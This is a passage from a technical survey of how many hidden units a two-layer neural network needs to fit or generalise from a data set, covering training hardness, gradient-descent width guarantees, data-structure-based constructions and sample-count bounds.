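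Lin and Vitter (1991), in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets*, describe the geometric problem behind this result as deciding whether two hyperplanes can cut out a quadrant that contains all the samples with label 1 and no others. Blum and Rivest proved that the problem is also NP-complete when the hyperplanes must be parallel, so it is hard even to tell whether a single slice between two parallel hyperplanes can contain exactly the samples with label 1. Baum's construction avoids that problem by using as many slices as necessary.

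Lin and Vitter extended the result to a network with one hidden unit whose output unit also receives the inputs directly. The boundary between its two classes is a zigzag of three pieces. They added two inputs to the quadrant problem and an XOR pattern on those inputs. The pattern forces one outer piece of the zigzag away from the original samples, leaving a quadrant. Training this network is therefore also NP-complete, and so is finding the fewest threshold units that fit a given data set.

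These theorems concern worst-case data sets, so they do not show that random data are hard to fit. They also let the number of inputs, d, grow. If d is fixed, we can settle the case of two hidden units in polynomial time by trying every pair of hyperplane splits, though for 1,000 samples with 10 inputs there are up to 7 × 10⁴⁶ pairs. The theorems do not imply that wider networks are hard to build. Baum's slices give one in polynomial time, and with n − 1 suitable hidden units we can find the output weights by solving a system of linear equations.

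*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, October 2026) considers a different task, which is to approximate a given function over the whole input space, to within a given error, using two hidden layers. It proves that finding the minimum number of hidden units for this task is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs d. The proof turns a logical formula into a function whose first input encodes true and false values as binary digits. If some choice of values satisfies the formula, the function has a narrow bump of height 1, and any approximation within the allowed error needs at least d + 2 hidden units, or 12 with 10 inputs. If no choice satisfies it, the function is so close to zero that the approximation needs no hidden units.

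The problem here is hard because it requires detecting a very narrow bump in a function that is given as a large network. This difficulty does not arise with a list of 1,000 samples, where every label can be read directly. The theorem therefore does not show how hard it is to fit a finite data set. It also does not cover networks with a single hidden layer.

### Gradient descent with very wide layers

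Gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Du, Poczós and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) that gradient descent fits any bounded real labels if the hidden layer is wide enough. They assume ReLU units without biases and inputs of length 1, no two parallel. The hidden weights start as independent standard normal draws. The output weights are set randomly to 1 or −1 and stay fixed, although a similar bound holds when both layers train.

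Their proof follows the n outputs of the network instead of its weights. Let u be the list of outputs and y the list of labels. When the steps are very small, the outputs obey

du/dt = H(y − u)

where H is an n × n matrix. Its entry for samples i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of hidden units that are on at both samples, which measures how much correcting the output at one sample also moves the output at the other. If H stayed constant, the error would shrink exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue of H. For random weights and a very wide layer, H is close to a fixed matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive because no two inputs are parallel.

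H changes only when hidden units turn on or off at some sample, and this is where the width comes in. In a wide network, each unit has to contribute only a little to the correction, so its weights move by at most about n/(λ₀√k). Du and colleagues show that H keeps its smallest eigenvalue above λ₀/2 if no unit's weights move by more than about λ₀/n². The first distance is smaller than the second when k is at least of order

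n⁶/λ₀⁴

The full bound also has p³ in its denominator, where p is the allowed probability of failure. With a step size η of order λ₀/n², each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2.

For 1,000 samples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and λ₀ is at most ½, so the formula requires over 10¹⁹ hidden units even before its constant is included. Du and colleagues used only simple probability bounds and expected a sharper analysis to show that far fewer units are enough. They point to a proof by Soudry and Carmon that once kd ≥ n, the training error is zero at every local minimum where it has a derivative. This does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches zero error, because a ReLU network's error also has points without a derivative, and training could end at one of them.

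### From n² parameters to n

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, brought the width down to a much smaller polynomial. They draw the inputs at random from a sphere, assume that n lies between d and a constant times d², and again train only the hidden weights. With softplus units, σ(t) = ln(1 + eᵗ), gradient descent fits any real labels if

kd ≥ Cn²

for some constant C. For ReLU units their condition is that k is at least of order n⁴/d³. In both cases the error shrinks by a factor of about 1 − c·d/n per step, so reducing it to a fraction ε of its starting value takes on the order of (n/d) ln(1/ε) steps.

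Oddly, these guarantees are worse than the one for an untrained hidden layer. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi also proved that for typical random data, a frozen layer of random units can fit any real labels once k is of order n, apart from logarithmic factors. Finding the output weights is then an ordinary least-squares problem. In early simulations, networks trained fastest at k = n − 1, the width at which a suitable frozen layer can fit every labelling.

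Their experiments suggested that training can succeed with far fewer units. They trained softplus and ReLU networks on 100 random samples with random real labels, varying the numbers of inputs and hidden units up to 25 each. Training went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding near the curve kd = n, and the boundary followed the curve more closely with 200 samples. The proved condition was therefore too strict by a factor of about n.

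Amit Daniely closed most of this gap for random labels in *Neural Networks Learning and Memorization with (almost) no Over-Parameterization* (2019). Daniely draws the samples uniformly from a sphere and labels them by coin tosses. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few samples at each step, then fits a fraction 1 − ε of the samples with a width of order n/d and about n/ε² steps, up to logarithmic factors. The result covers ReLU and most other common units. The hidden units start in pairs with identical input weights and opposite output weights, so the network's output is zero at first. The output weights are unusually large, so that small changes to the hidden weights have a big effect.

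This is not quite memorising the data, because the width also grows like 1/ε². Fitting all 1,000 samples requires ε below 1/1,000, which multiplies the width by more than a million.

Daniely (2020), in *Memorizing Gaussians with no over-parameterizaion via gradient decent on neural networks*, removed that problem with a single gradient step. The inputs are independent normal draws, the labels are again random, and the hidden units start with input weights that are perpendicular to one another. With high probability, one step on the whole data set fits every label if

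n ≤ dk/log⁴ d and k ≥ log⁴ d

The step adds a small multiple of every sample to the weights of every hidden unit, with signs that depend on the labels. At a given sample, that sample's own contributions all push the output towards the right label and add up to about ln d. The other samples point in nearly perpendicular directions and have random labels, so their contributions mostly cancel, leaving only about √(ln d).

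The cancellation requires the slope of σ to average to zero on normally distributed inputs, which keeps the changes in different units from reinforcing one another. The absolute value has this property, but ReLU does not. The theorem also gives no useful result for 10 inputs, because at most 10 weight vectors can be mutually perpendicular in 10 dimensions, while log⁴ d is 28.

The table omits constants and logarithms from each width. The last column shows only the scale, since most of these theorems assume many more inputs than 10.

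| Guarantee | Hidden units | Labels | Width | 1,000 samples, 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | any bounded | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | over 10¹⁹ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | any real | n⁴/d³ | 10⁹ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | softplus | any real | n²/d | 100,000 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, frozen hidden layer | ReLU or smooth | any real | n | 1,000 |
| Daniely, most samples | ReLU and others | random binary | n/d | 100 |
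| Daniely, all samples in one step | absolute value and similar | random binary | n/d | 100 |

### A linear model with kd features

In most of these proofs the weights stay close to where they started. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, studied what a network can fit under that restriction. If the input weights of unit j change from wⱼ to wⱼ + vⱼ and vⱼ is small, the output changes by approximately

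a₁σ′(w₁·x)(v₁·x) + … + aₖσ′(wₖ·x)(vₖ·x)

The starting weights are fixed, so this is a linear function of the kd numbers in v₁ to vₖ. The network behaves like a linear model with kd features in place of the d inputs, each the product of σ′(wⱼ·x) and one input. As with the Jacobian described earlier, fitting every possible choice of real labels requires the n equations in these kd unknowns to be independent.

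Montanari and Zhong proved that they are independent almost as soon as there are enough unknowns. For random inputs on a sphere and random starting weights, the linear model can fit any real labels with high probability if

kd/(log kd)ᶜ ≥ n

where C is a constant that they do not specify. Here n and d both grow, with n at least proportional to d and at most a fixed power of it. Nearly all common units qualify, including ReLU. In a simulation with 20 inputs and ReLU units, the training error dropped to zero almost exactly where kd passed n, so the logarithms may come from the proof.

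Gradient descent would still be very slow if the equations were independent but nearly redundant. Montanari and Zhong also found the smallest eigenvalue of the counterpart of H, the matrix that controls training speed. When n is larger than d but well below d², this eigenvalue approaches the variance of σ′ on a normally distributed input. For ReLU, that variance is ¼, half the average eigenvalue, so no direction trains much more slowly than the rest.

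A real network follows the linear model only while its weights stay near their starting values. Multiplying the output by a large factor s can keep them there, because tiny weight changes are then enough to fit the labels. Montanari and Zhong adapt an earlier theorem to show that gradient descent with very small steps then fits the data exponentially fast if kd exceeds n by logarithmic factors and s is at least of order n/√(kd). The theorem requires σ to have a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU. With s of order 1, a more common scale, the second condition becomes kd ≥ Cn², as in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem. The gap between n and n² therefore comes partly from how the network is scaled, and Montanari and Zhong expect better proofs to narrow it.

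### Bounded weights and a positive margin

In the other direction, Montanari and Zhong proved that no training method can fit many more than kd random labels, provided that the weights are not too large and the outputs are not too close to zero. The margin at a sample is the size of f there when its sign is right. Suppose that the inputs are normally distributed and the labels random, that each hidden unit's input weights have length at most L, and that the output weights have root-mean-square size at most L. If the network can get clearly more than half of the labels right with a margin above δ, then n is at most of order

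kd × log(Ld/δ)

If L and 1/δ grow no faster than a power of d, this is kd log d.

The proof replaces the continuous range of weights with a finite grid. Any one setting of the weights is very unlikely to get clearly more than half of n random labels right, so the number of settings needed for success grows exponentially with n. The grid gets wider as L increases and finer as δ decreases, and the number of settings is bounded only when both limits are in place.

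Two single-unit networks show that neither condition can be dropped. The sine unit described earlier fits every labelling of almost any set of points, with outputs well away from zero, but it needs an enormous input weight. The second unit uses σ(t) = t² sin(1/t), with σ(0) = 0, and an input weight γ close to zero. Its output at a point x is γ²x² sin(1/(γx)), which changes sign faster and faster as γ shrinks, so it also fits every labelling of almost any set of points, with a tiny weight but a margin of only order γ². Requiring a margin without limiting the weights would have no effect anyway, because multiplying the output weights by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 without changing the predicted labels.

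### What a narrow network costs in weight size

The conditions on L and δ are a reminder that k is not the only measure of a network's size. The total weight adds up, over the hidden units, the size of the output weight times the length of the unit's input weights and bias:

T = |a₁|√(|w₁|² + b₁²) + … + |aₖ|√(|wₖ|² + bₖ²)

The total size of a network's weights, T, often predicts generalisation better than the number of units does. Bubeck and colleagues asked how small T can be when a network fits random labels of 1 and −1 on n points of length 1.

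Suppose the fit is only approximate, with a total squared error of at most n/2. Expanding the square shows that the sum of yᵢf(xᵢ) over the samples must then be at least n/4. This sum measures how well the outputs line up with the labels, and each hidden unit contributes to it in proportion to its share of T. At least one unit, rescaled so that its weights and bias have length 1, must therefore line up with the labels to the extent of n/(4T). But no unit can line up well with coin tosses. The sum of yᵢxᵢ is a random walk of n steps of length 1, so its typical length is only √n, and for ReLU units the best achievable alignment is at most 2√n on average. Hence

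T ≥ √n/8

which is about 4 for 1,000 samples. The bound holds for any width, so adding units does not get around it.

The 4n/d ReLU units that imitate Baum's slices have a far larger total weight. Their output weights have size 1/δ, where δ sets the small difference between paired units. With n random samples, the nearest one outside a slice is likely to be very close to it, so δ must be tiny. Bubeck and colleagues estimate that δ can be no larger than about 1/(n√d), which gives a single unit a weight of about n√d. Summed over about n/d units, T is at least on the order of n²/√d. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, that is about 316,000, compared with 32 for √n.

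Keeping the weights near their random starting values helps only somewhat. Bubeck and colleagues built such a network from pairs of ReLU units, where each pair is again a difference divided by a small δ. Its width is of order n/d, up to logarithmic factors, but its total weight is at least of order n√n, or about 32,000 for 1,000 samples.

They then found a construction that keeps both numbers small. It adds one unit at a time, choosing each so that its outputs align with the remaining errors. If r is the vector of remaining errors and the new unit's outputs g satisfy r·g ≥ α|r|² and |g|² ≤ β|r|², then adding (α/β)g to the network's output multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − α²/β. Repeating this (β/α²) ln(1/ε) times reduces the squared error to at most a fraction ε of its starting value.

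Bubeck and colleagues use complex numbers to avoid dividing by a small δ. They take a smooth function φ and change the weights from w to w + zv, where z is a complex number of size 1. Averaging φ((w + zv)·x)/z over the unit circle leaves only φ′(w·x)(v·x), because every other term in the expansion in powers of z averages to zero. This is the same linear term that the difference of two units isolates, but v no longer has to be tiny.

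ReLU has no suitable extension to complex numbers, so the calculation uses a polynomial for φ and then rewrites the result as an average of ordinary ReLU units with moderate weights. At least one unit in that average must correlate with the errors about as well as the average does, and the method adds that unit to the network.

For well-spread data, such as random points on a sphere, with n at most a power of d, the width is of order n/(dε) and the total weight is of order √n/ε, up to logarithmic factors. Both are close to the smallest possible when ε is fixed. The fit has a mean squared error of about ε and may leave out roughly d of the samples.

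The bound on the width contains a power of ln n that depends on how well spread the samples are. For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, that factor alone is at least 10⁷⁵, so the theorem gives no usable width for a data set of this size. It does show that a narrow network does not need huge weights when n and d are very large.

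## When the structure of the data changes the width needed

Most of the widths so far cover the hardest labels, which alternate along a curve or are random. Real classes usually form groups. For example, a handwritten 7 with a few altered pixels is still a 7. About n/d threshold units are enough to fit any labelling of n samples in general position in d dimensions, but a grouped labelling may need far fewer, and that number may stop growing as n increases.

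### Counting intervals along a line

Valavi and Ramadge (2018), in *An Upper-Bound on the Required Size of a Neural Network Classifier*, project the samples onto a line and count the intervals in which the label stays constant. If some direction gives s + 1 intervals, a two-layer network with s hidden units can fit the data, however many samples each interval contains.

Suppose 1,000 samples with 10 inputs have projections u·x between 0 and 4. The label is 0 below 1, 1 between 1 and 2, 0 between 2 and 3, and 1 above 3. Then s = 3, and three threshold units fit all the labels:

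f(x) = −½ + [u·x > 1] − [u·x > 2] + [u·x > 3]

This network has 37 parameters, compared with 1,201 for the 100-unit network built from Baum's slices. Classifying a million samples with the same four intervals would require no more than 37 parameters.

Valavi and Ramadge use ReLU units that share one direction, much like the construction of Zhang and colleagues, but with one bend for each label change instead of one for each sample. For two classes, this takes d + 2s parameters plus an output bias, where s is the number of label changes. In the worst case, the label changes between every pair of neighbouring samples, so s is n − 1. Even then, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need only about 100,000 parameters, while one of the standard networks that Valavi and Ramadge trained to zero error on these images has 25.6 million. They leave open how well their small network would generalise.

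The saving depends on whether some direction gives a small s. For 1,000 samples with coin-toss labels, s would be about 500 in any given direction, five times the width of Baum's network. The method also fails when one class surrounds the other, like a shell around a ball. Every projection puts some of the shell's points among the ball's, so s keeps growing with the number of samples.

### One unit per face

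A few hyperplanes can still enclose the inner class. Lee, Mammadov and Ye (2024), in *Defining Neural Network Architecture through Polytope Structures of Dataset*, consider a class that fills a convex polytope, which is a convex region with flat faces. They proved that m ReLU units are enough for a polytope with m faces if the other class keeps some distance from it. One way to see this is to write the polytope as the set where uⱼ·x ≤ cⱼ for every face j, and to take

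f(x) = ½ − M × [r(u₁·x − c₁) + … + r(uₘ·x − cₘ)]

Inside the polytope every ReLU unit is off, so f = ½. Outside, at least one is on, and a large enough M makes f negative throughout the other class. A ten-dimensional cube has 20 faces, so 20 units are enough. Lee and colleagues give a lower bound of 19 if the gap around the cube is narrow. The number of samples does not matter, because the network classifies every point in both regions correctly.

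When a class needs several polytopes, Lee and colleagues add a second hidden layer with one unit per polytope. They also used trained networks to search for polytopes, and found that at most two, with fewer than 30 faces each, were enough to distinguish any one class of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) or CIFAR-10 from the rest. This does not save units on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images with 3,072 inputs each. If all the training images were in general position, two of Baum's slices, or four threshold units, could pick out any 5,000 training images.

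### Covering a class with balls

In *Memorization With Neural Nets*, Dirksen, Finke and Genzel describe a randomised algorithm that builds a network to suit the given samples. The network has three layers, two hidden and one output, so its widths are not directly comparable with k. Unlike the search for polytopes, the algorithm is guaranteed to fit the data.

The algorithm first draws random hyperplanes, each of which becomes a threshold unit in the first hidden layer. Their directions are normally distributed, and their shifts are uniformly distributed over a range at least as wide as the data. It stops drawing when, for every pair of samples with opposite labels, some unit is off at the sample with label 0 and on at the one with label 1.

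The algorithm then picks a sample with label 0, keeps only the first-layer units that are off there, and counts how many of them are on at each of the other samples. The count is zero at the chosen sample and at least one at every sample with label 1. Suppose the lowest count among the samples with label 1 is 40. A second-layer unit that turns on when the count is below 40 then detects the chosen sample and no sample with label 1. It also detects nearby samples with label 0, because few hyperplanes pass between points that are close together. The algorithm sets the detected samples aside and repeats the step with another sample with label 0 until none remain. The output unit gives label 0 if any second-layer unit is on.

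With many hyperplanes and a wide range of shifts, the number of hyperplanes separating two points is nearly proportional to the distance between them. Each second-layer unit therefore covers roughly a ball around its sample, extending to the nearest sample of the other class. The balls are large far from the class boundary, so a few of them can cover most of a class.

The guarantee counts such balls. Suppose that M₀ balls cover the samples with label 0 and M₁ cover those with label 1, and that each ball is small compared with the distance from its centre to the centres of the other class. Let the data lie within a distance R of the origin, with centres of opposite classes at least δ apart. Then, with high probability, the second layer needs at most M₀ units, and the first needs a number of order

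(R/δ) × log(2M₀M₁) + Rω

Here ω measures how spread out the samples within a ball are, relative to the ball's distance from the other class. If the samples lie in an r-dimensional subspace, ω is at most of order r/δ. None of these quantities has to grow with n, and a network of this size exists even for classes with infinitely many points. This is consistent with the VC bounds, which limit how many arbitrary labels a network can fit. If samples on a line have alternating labels, each sample with label 0 needs its own ball, so the second layer grows in proportion to n.

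Dirksen and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm with a fixed first-layer width on Two Moons, a synthetic data set of two interleaved half-circles in the plane. With 1,000 samples, it never fitted the data when all the hyperplanes passed through the origin, but it did so reliably once the hyperplanes' shifts from the origin were large enough and the first layer was wide enough. The second layer had far fewer units than there were samples. The first-layer width needed rose with the number of samples up to about 800,000 samples, then stayed constant.

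The results on real images were mixed. With 5,000 first-layer units, the second layer stopped growing as samples were added when separating 1s from 9s in MNIST, but it grew almost in proportion to the number of samples for 1s and 8s. For most other pairs of digits, its size did not level off completely either. Dirksen and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be too small to show the effect or that its classes may overlap. With all ten classes of CIFAR-10, the second layer was very large relative to the number of images, and the researchers doubt that balls are the right shape for image data.

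Grouping samples into balls can also hide a very simple structure. Suppose the two classes lie on two parallel lines, and each sample is closer to the other line than to its neighbours on its own line. Each ball then holds a single sample. Yet projecting the samples across the lines puts each class in its own interval, so one hidden unit is enough.

Two related results need only one hidden layer. *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (2022) proves that, after a wide enough layer of random ReLU units, the output unit can separate the two classes with a single hyperplane. According to Dirksen and colleagues, the width this result requires grows polynomially with the number of balls, while the width in their own result grows linearly. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) considers classes lying in two different r-dimensional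 subspaces. The width that a random layer needs is then polynomial in r, and in simulations it did not depend on the number of inputs d.

### A margin for gradient descent

Gradient descent can also need fewer hidden units when the labels are closely related to the inputs. For a fixed input dimension, the general training guarantees need a width that grows at least in proportion to n. *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) replaces most of that dependence on n with a dependence on a margin γ. It uses the same ReLU network and unit-length inputs as Du and colleagues. The labels y are 1 and −1, and the training loss at a sample is ln(1 + e^(−yf)).

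The margin comes from the linear model described earlier, in which unit j adds vⱼ·x to the output when it is on. An infinitely wide network has a unit for every weight vector z. The condition requires a rule v(z) that gives each unit a change of length at most 1, such that every sample satisfies

y × (average over z of [z·x > 0] v(z)·x) ≥ γ

where z is normally distributed. Since a unit is on for only half of all z, γ can't exceed ½. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes with every sample at least γ₀ away from it, giving all units the same change yields γ = γ₀/2.

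A network of width k replaces the average over all z with an average over k random units. The chance that this is off by more than γ/2 at a given sample shrinks exponentially with kγ². A width of order (ln n)/γ² is therefore enough to keep the sign right at all n samples at once, and this is why n enters only through a logarithm. Training then moves the weights and switches some units on or off, and keeping that under control costs more powers of γ. The full condition is

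k ≥ 65,536 × [√(2 ln(4n/p)) + ln(4/ε)]² / γ⁸

With probability at least 1 − 3p, the training loss averaged over the samples then falls to ε or lower.

For 1,000 samples, an ε of 0.0006 is small enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training sample correctly. With p = 0.01 and the best possible margin of ½, the formula gives about 3 billion hidden units. That is far below the 10¹⁹ of Du and colleagues but still too large to be a useful recommendation. The main improvement is that the width grows slowly with n. For a million samples with the same margin, and ε reduced to match, the formula gives a width only 2.5 times larger.

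Ji and Telgarsky proved that when labels are random, the margin is at most 1/√(20n) with 90% probability. For 1,000 samples, this limit is 0.007, and the formula then gives a width above 10²⁴.

They contrast this with a noisy version of XOR. One of the first two inputs is zero, and the label depends only on which one. The other d − 2 inputs have random signs, and all nonzero inputs have the same magnitude. The margin is at least 1/(60d), even though there are 2ᵈ possible samples. With 20 inputs and all of the roughly one million samples, the margin is at least 1/1,200, compared with at most about 1/4,600 for random labels. With 10 inputs and all 1,024 samples, the guaranteed margin of 1/600 is too small to distinguish the real labels from random ones.

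Four ReLU units solve the task for any d:

f(x) = r(x₁) + r(−x₁) − r(x₂) − r(−x₂)

This equals |x₁| − |x₂|. But Ji and Telgarsky also proved that for d ≥ 20 and a width of at most √(d − 2)/4, with probability 1/2 the linear model at the random starting weights can't fit even four chosen samples. With 1,602 inputs, this result applies to widths up to 10. Gradient descent might still succeed at these widths by moving the weights further, but a proof couldn't rely on the linear model.

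*Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) reduces the required width's dependence on 1/γ from the eighth power to the fourth, with the width growing as log⁴ n. For deeper ReLU classifiers, the width required in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) still depends on the eighth power of 1/γ.

### Labels that must hold in a ball

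Some requirements instead raise the width needed, such as robustness to small changes in the input, which Baum's thin slices lack. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) require the network to give the right label throughout a ball around each training sample. Balls around samples with different labels must not overlap, so the radius can be at most half the smallest distance between such samples. The robustness ratio ρ is the chosen radius divided by this maximum.

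They proved that for every n and d there is a data set on which the first hidden layer needs a width of at least

ρ² × min(n − 1, d)

whatever layers come after it.

For n = d + 1, the data set consists of the origin, with label 0, and the d points at distance 1 along the coordinate axes, with label 1. Samples with different labels are 1 apart, so each ball has radius ρ/2. The directions in which an input can move without changing the weighted sum of any hidden unit form a subspace of dimension at least d − k. If the difference between two inputs lies in this subspace, the network gives both the same output.

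The differences between points in an axis point's ball and points in the origin's ball fill a ball of radius ρ around the axis point. The subspace can't intersect this larger ball, so its distance from every axis point is at least ρ. For a subspace of dimension d − k, the squared distances to the d axis points add up to k, so at least one of these distances is √(k/d) or less. Therefore ρ ≤ √(k/d), which gives k ≥ ρ²d.

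With 10 inputs and these 11 samples, the first layer needs at least 3 units for ρ = 0.5, 5 for ρ = 0.7 and 9 for ρ = 0.9. Without the balls, one hyperplane is enough. The hyperplane x₁ + … + x₁₀ = ½ is about 0.158 from every sample, so it also works for balls up to ρ = 0.316, the same value above which the bound exceeds one unit.

For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, the bound is at most 10, well below the 100 threshold units that arbitrary labels can require. The bound matters more when there are many inputs. A single hyperplane can fit any labelling of 1,000 samples in general position with 1,000 inputs, but for ρ = 0.9 some data sets of this size need at least 810 first-layer units.

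When n exceeds d, Kim and colleagues match this bound up to logarithmic factors with deeper ReLU networks. Their first layer projects the data onto m dimensions, which can shrink the distances between samples by a factor of about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged, so m must be of order ρ²d to keep the balls apart. If ρ is at most 1/(5n√d), about 0.00006 for 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, roughly √n parameters are enough, about as many as Vardi and colleagues use to fit the samples alone.

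## Sample count as a limit on useful width

For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs in general position, 100 threshold units can fit the labels perfectly even if the labels have nothing to do with the inputs, so a perfect fit is weak evidence about new points. With 11 units, the chance that the network can fit coin-toss labels is at most about 2⁻⁴⁸, so a perfect fit is strong evidence that the labels depend on the inputs.

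This classical argument for an upper limit on width only rules out coin tosses. A builder also wants the network's error, the probability that it gets a new sample wrong, to be below some small ε such as 10%.

### From counting to a guarantee

If a network's weights are fixed before seeing any data and its error is above 10%, the probability that it classifies all 1,000 samples correctly is below 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻¹⁵². Training, however, uses the samples to choose among infinitely many networks, and we can't add up infinitely many small probabilities. The networks can label the samples in only finitely many ways, but which labellings they can produce depends on where the samples fall.

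The standard way around this uses an imaginary second set of n samples. Suppose some network fits all the training samples but has an error above ε. If εn ≥ 8, this network makes at least εn/2 mistakes on the second set with probability at least 1/2.

Now pool the 2n samples. Networks of width k can give them at most C(2n, d)ᵏ × C(2n, k) labellings, by the product from Baum and Haussler's counting argument, and so at most that many patterns of right and wrong answers. Take one pattern with at least εn/2 mistakes. Since all the samples come from the same source, we can pair each training sample with one from the second set and toss a coin to decide which of the two counts as the training sample. The chance that every mistake lands in the second set is at most 2^(−εn/2). Adding this up over all the patterns, and doubling it to allow for the "one half" above, gives

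probability of a misleading fit ≤ 2 × C(2n, d)ᵏ × C(2n, k) × 2^(−εn/2)

The two counts grow like powers of n, while the last factor shrinks exponentially, so with enough samples the product becomes tiny. This is an example of uniform convergence. The bound covers every network of the given width at once, so it holds for whatever weights training produces.

For 10 inputs, an ε of 10% and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 5,200 samples for two hidden units and about 2,150 for a single hyperplane, for which C(2n, d) is the whole count. With 1,000 samples, a perfect fit guarantees an error below 19% for the hyperplane and below 41% for two hidden units. The bound for three units is useless because it is above 50%.

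### Baum and Haussler's theorem

Trained networks often get a few training samples wrong. Baum and Haussler therefore used a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik that tolerates some mistakes. The probability that some network gets at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training samples right and still has an error above ε is at most

8 × (2eNn/W)^W × e^(−εn/16)

where N = k + 1 is again the number of computing units. When ε is below ½ and

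n ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε)

this probability is less than 8e^(−1.5W). The theorem holds for any distribution of samples, provided that new samples come from the same one, and the labels may be partly random.

A network with 10 inputs and two hidden units has W = 25 and N = 3. For an error of 10%, the formula requires about 55,000 training samples, and the network must classify 95% of them correctly. The confidence is then needlessly high, with a failure probability below 10⁻¹⁵. With 1,000 samples, the theorem gives no guarantee for any network with a hidden layer, since even one hidden unit with 10 inputs and an ε near 50% requires more than 4,000. Baum and Haussler called the constant 32 an overestimate and made no serious attempt to reduce it.

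They also considered training methods that start with a large network and set as many weights as possible to zero. If the original network has E connections and the pruned one has W weights and biases on N units, the logarithm becomes ln(32NE/ε). With 10 inputs, a network pruned from 100 hidden units to two needs about 111,000 samples, compared with 55,000 for one that starts with two. The full 100-unit network would need about 4 million. Starting with a wide network therefore adds relatively little to the sample requirement if training keeps only a small part of it.

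### The converse and Widrow's rule

In the worst case, no training method can manage with very few samples. For a network with k threshold units and an ε of at most 1/8, Baum and Haussler proved that any method using fewer than

(2⌊k/2⌋d − 1)/(32ε)

samples fails on some distribution. Some setting of the weights classifies that distribution perfectly, yet the method has at least a 1% chance of choosing weights with an error above ε.

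Such a distribution keeps most of a shattered set out of the training sample. For example, suppose a network with 100 units and 10 inputs shatters a set of 1,000 points, and the distribution gives one of them probability 0.2 and spreads the other 0.8 evenly over the remaining 999. A training set of 312 samples then contains only about 250 draws from the 999, so at least about 749 of them never appear, and these have a total probability of about 0.6. Because the set is shattered, their labels could be anything. If the labels were decided by coin tosses, any method would get half of the unseen ones wrong on average, for an error of about 30%. For any given method, at least one labelling must therefore give an error at least as high as this average.

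When k and d are large, kd is close to W. Without their constants and logarithms, the theorem and its converse both give

n ≈ W/ε

An error of 10% corresponds to ten samples per weight, the rule of thumb Bernard Widrow suggested in 1987. Solving for the width gives k ≈ (εn − 1)/(d + 2). For 1,000 samples with 10 inputs, this is 8.25, so Widrow's rule allows 8 hidden units. Halving the permitted error to 5% lowers the limit to 4.

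With 10 inputs and an error of 10%, the sample counts compare as follows:

| Hidden units | Parameters (W) | Worst case fails below | Widrow's rule | Enough if the fit is perfect (99% confidence) | Enough by Baum and Haussler's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 6 | 250 | 5,200 | 55,000 |
| 8 | 97 | 25 | 970 | 24,000 | 247,000 |
| 100 | 1,201 | 313 | 12,010 | 378,000 | 4,000,000 |

Widrow's figures lie between the proved bounds, but the gap is so wide that many other rules would too. Baum and Haussler expected the true constants to be closer to 1 and thought the logarithm might be unnecessary in practice, citing Widrow's experience. The constant in the rule is therefore supported by that experience, not by a proof. When d is at least 4, part of the logarithm is unavoidable in the worst case, because Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii's shattered sets raise the lower bound to order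 (kd log k)/ε.

Under the theorem, enough samples and a good training fit are sufficient grounds for trusting the network. Having fewer samples is not in itself a reason to distrust it, because nobody has shown that the condition is necessary for ordinary data. The converse does not show this either, since it covers only one contrived distribution for each training method and, for 1,000 samples and a 10% error, only networks with at least 322 units. The theorem also does not establish that 8 units is a good choice. If 8 units cannot get 95% of the training samples right, the guarantee does not apply, however many samples there are.

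### Letting the width grow with the samples

Statisticians also ask what happens when k grows along with n. A training method is universally consistent if, for every distribution, its error approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve. (Noisy labels can keep that lowest error well above zero.) Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, credit András Faragó and Gábor Lugosi with proving in 1993 that two-layer networks of sigmoidal units can achieve this if

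k → ∞ and k log n / n → 0

The width has to grow with the sample count n because a network of fixed width cannot approximate every class boundary, but it has to grow slowly enough for uniform convergence to hold. When labels are noisy, the gap between training error and true error is at most of order √(W log n / n), where the number of weights W is proportional to the number of hidden units k for fixed input dimension d. Because of the square root, the required number of samples grows like 1/ε². In Baum and Haussler's theorem it grows only like 1/ε, because the theorem covers only networks whose training error is already below ε/2.

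These conditions do not give a width for any particular data set. Both k = √n and k = 1,000√n satisfy them, but with 1,000 samples the first gives about 32 units and the second about 31,600. Widrow's rule with a fixed ε makes k proportional to n, which grows slightly too fast to satisfy the conditions. The proof also requires finding the network that makes the fewest training mistakes, which Ko and Huo describe as computationally infeasible.

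For a class of smooth problems, Faragó and Lugosi proved that the excess over the lowest error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), up to a constant. A rough calculation explains this rate. Suppose the network estimates the probability of label 1 at each point. Warren Sarle, in a list of frequently asked questions about neural networks, cites a result of Andrew Barron by which k sigmoidal units can approximate a sufficiently smooth function with a mean squared error of order 1/k. Learning about kd weights from n noisy samples adds an error of order kd log n / n. The sum is smallest when k is of order

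√(n/(d log n))

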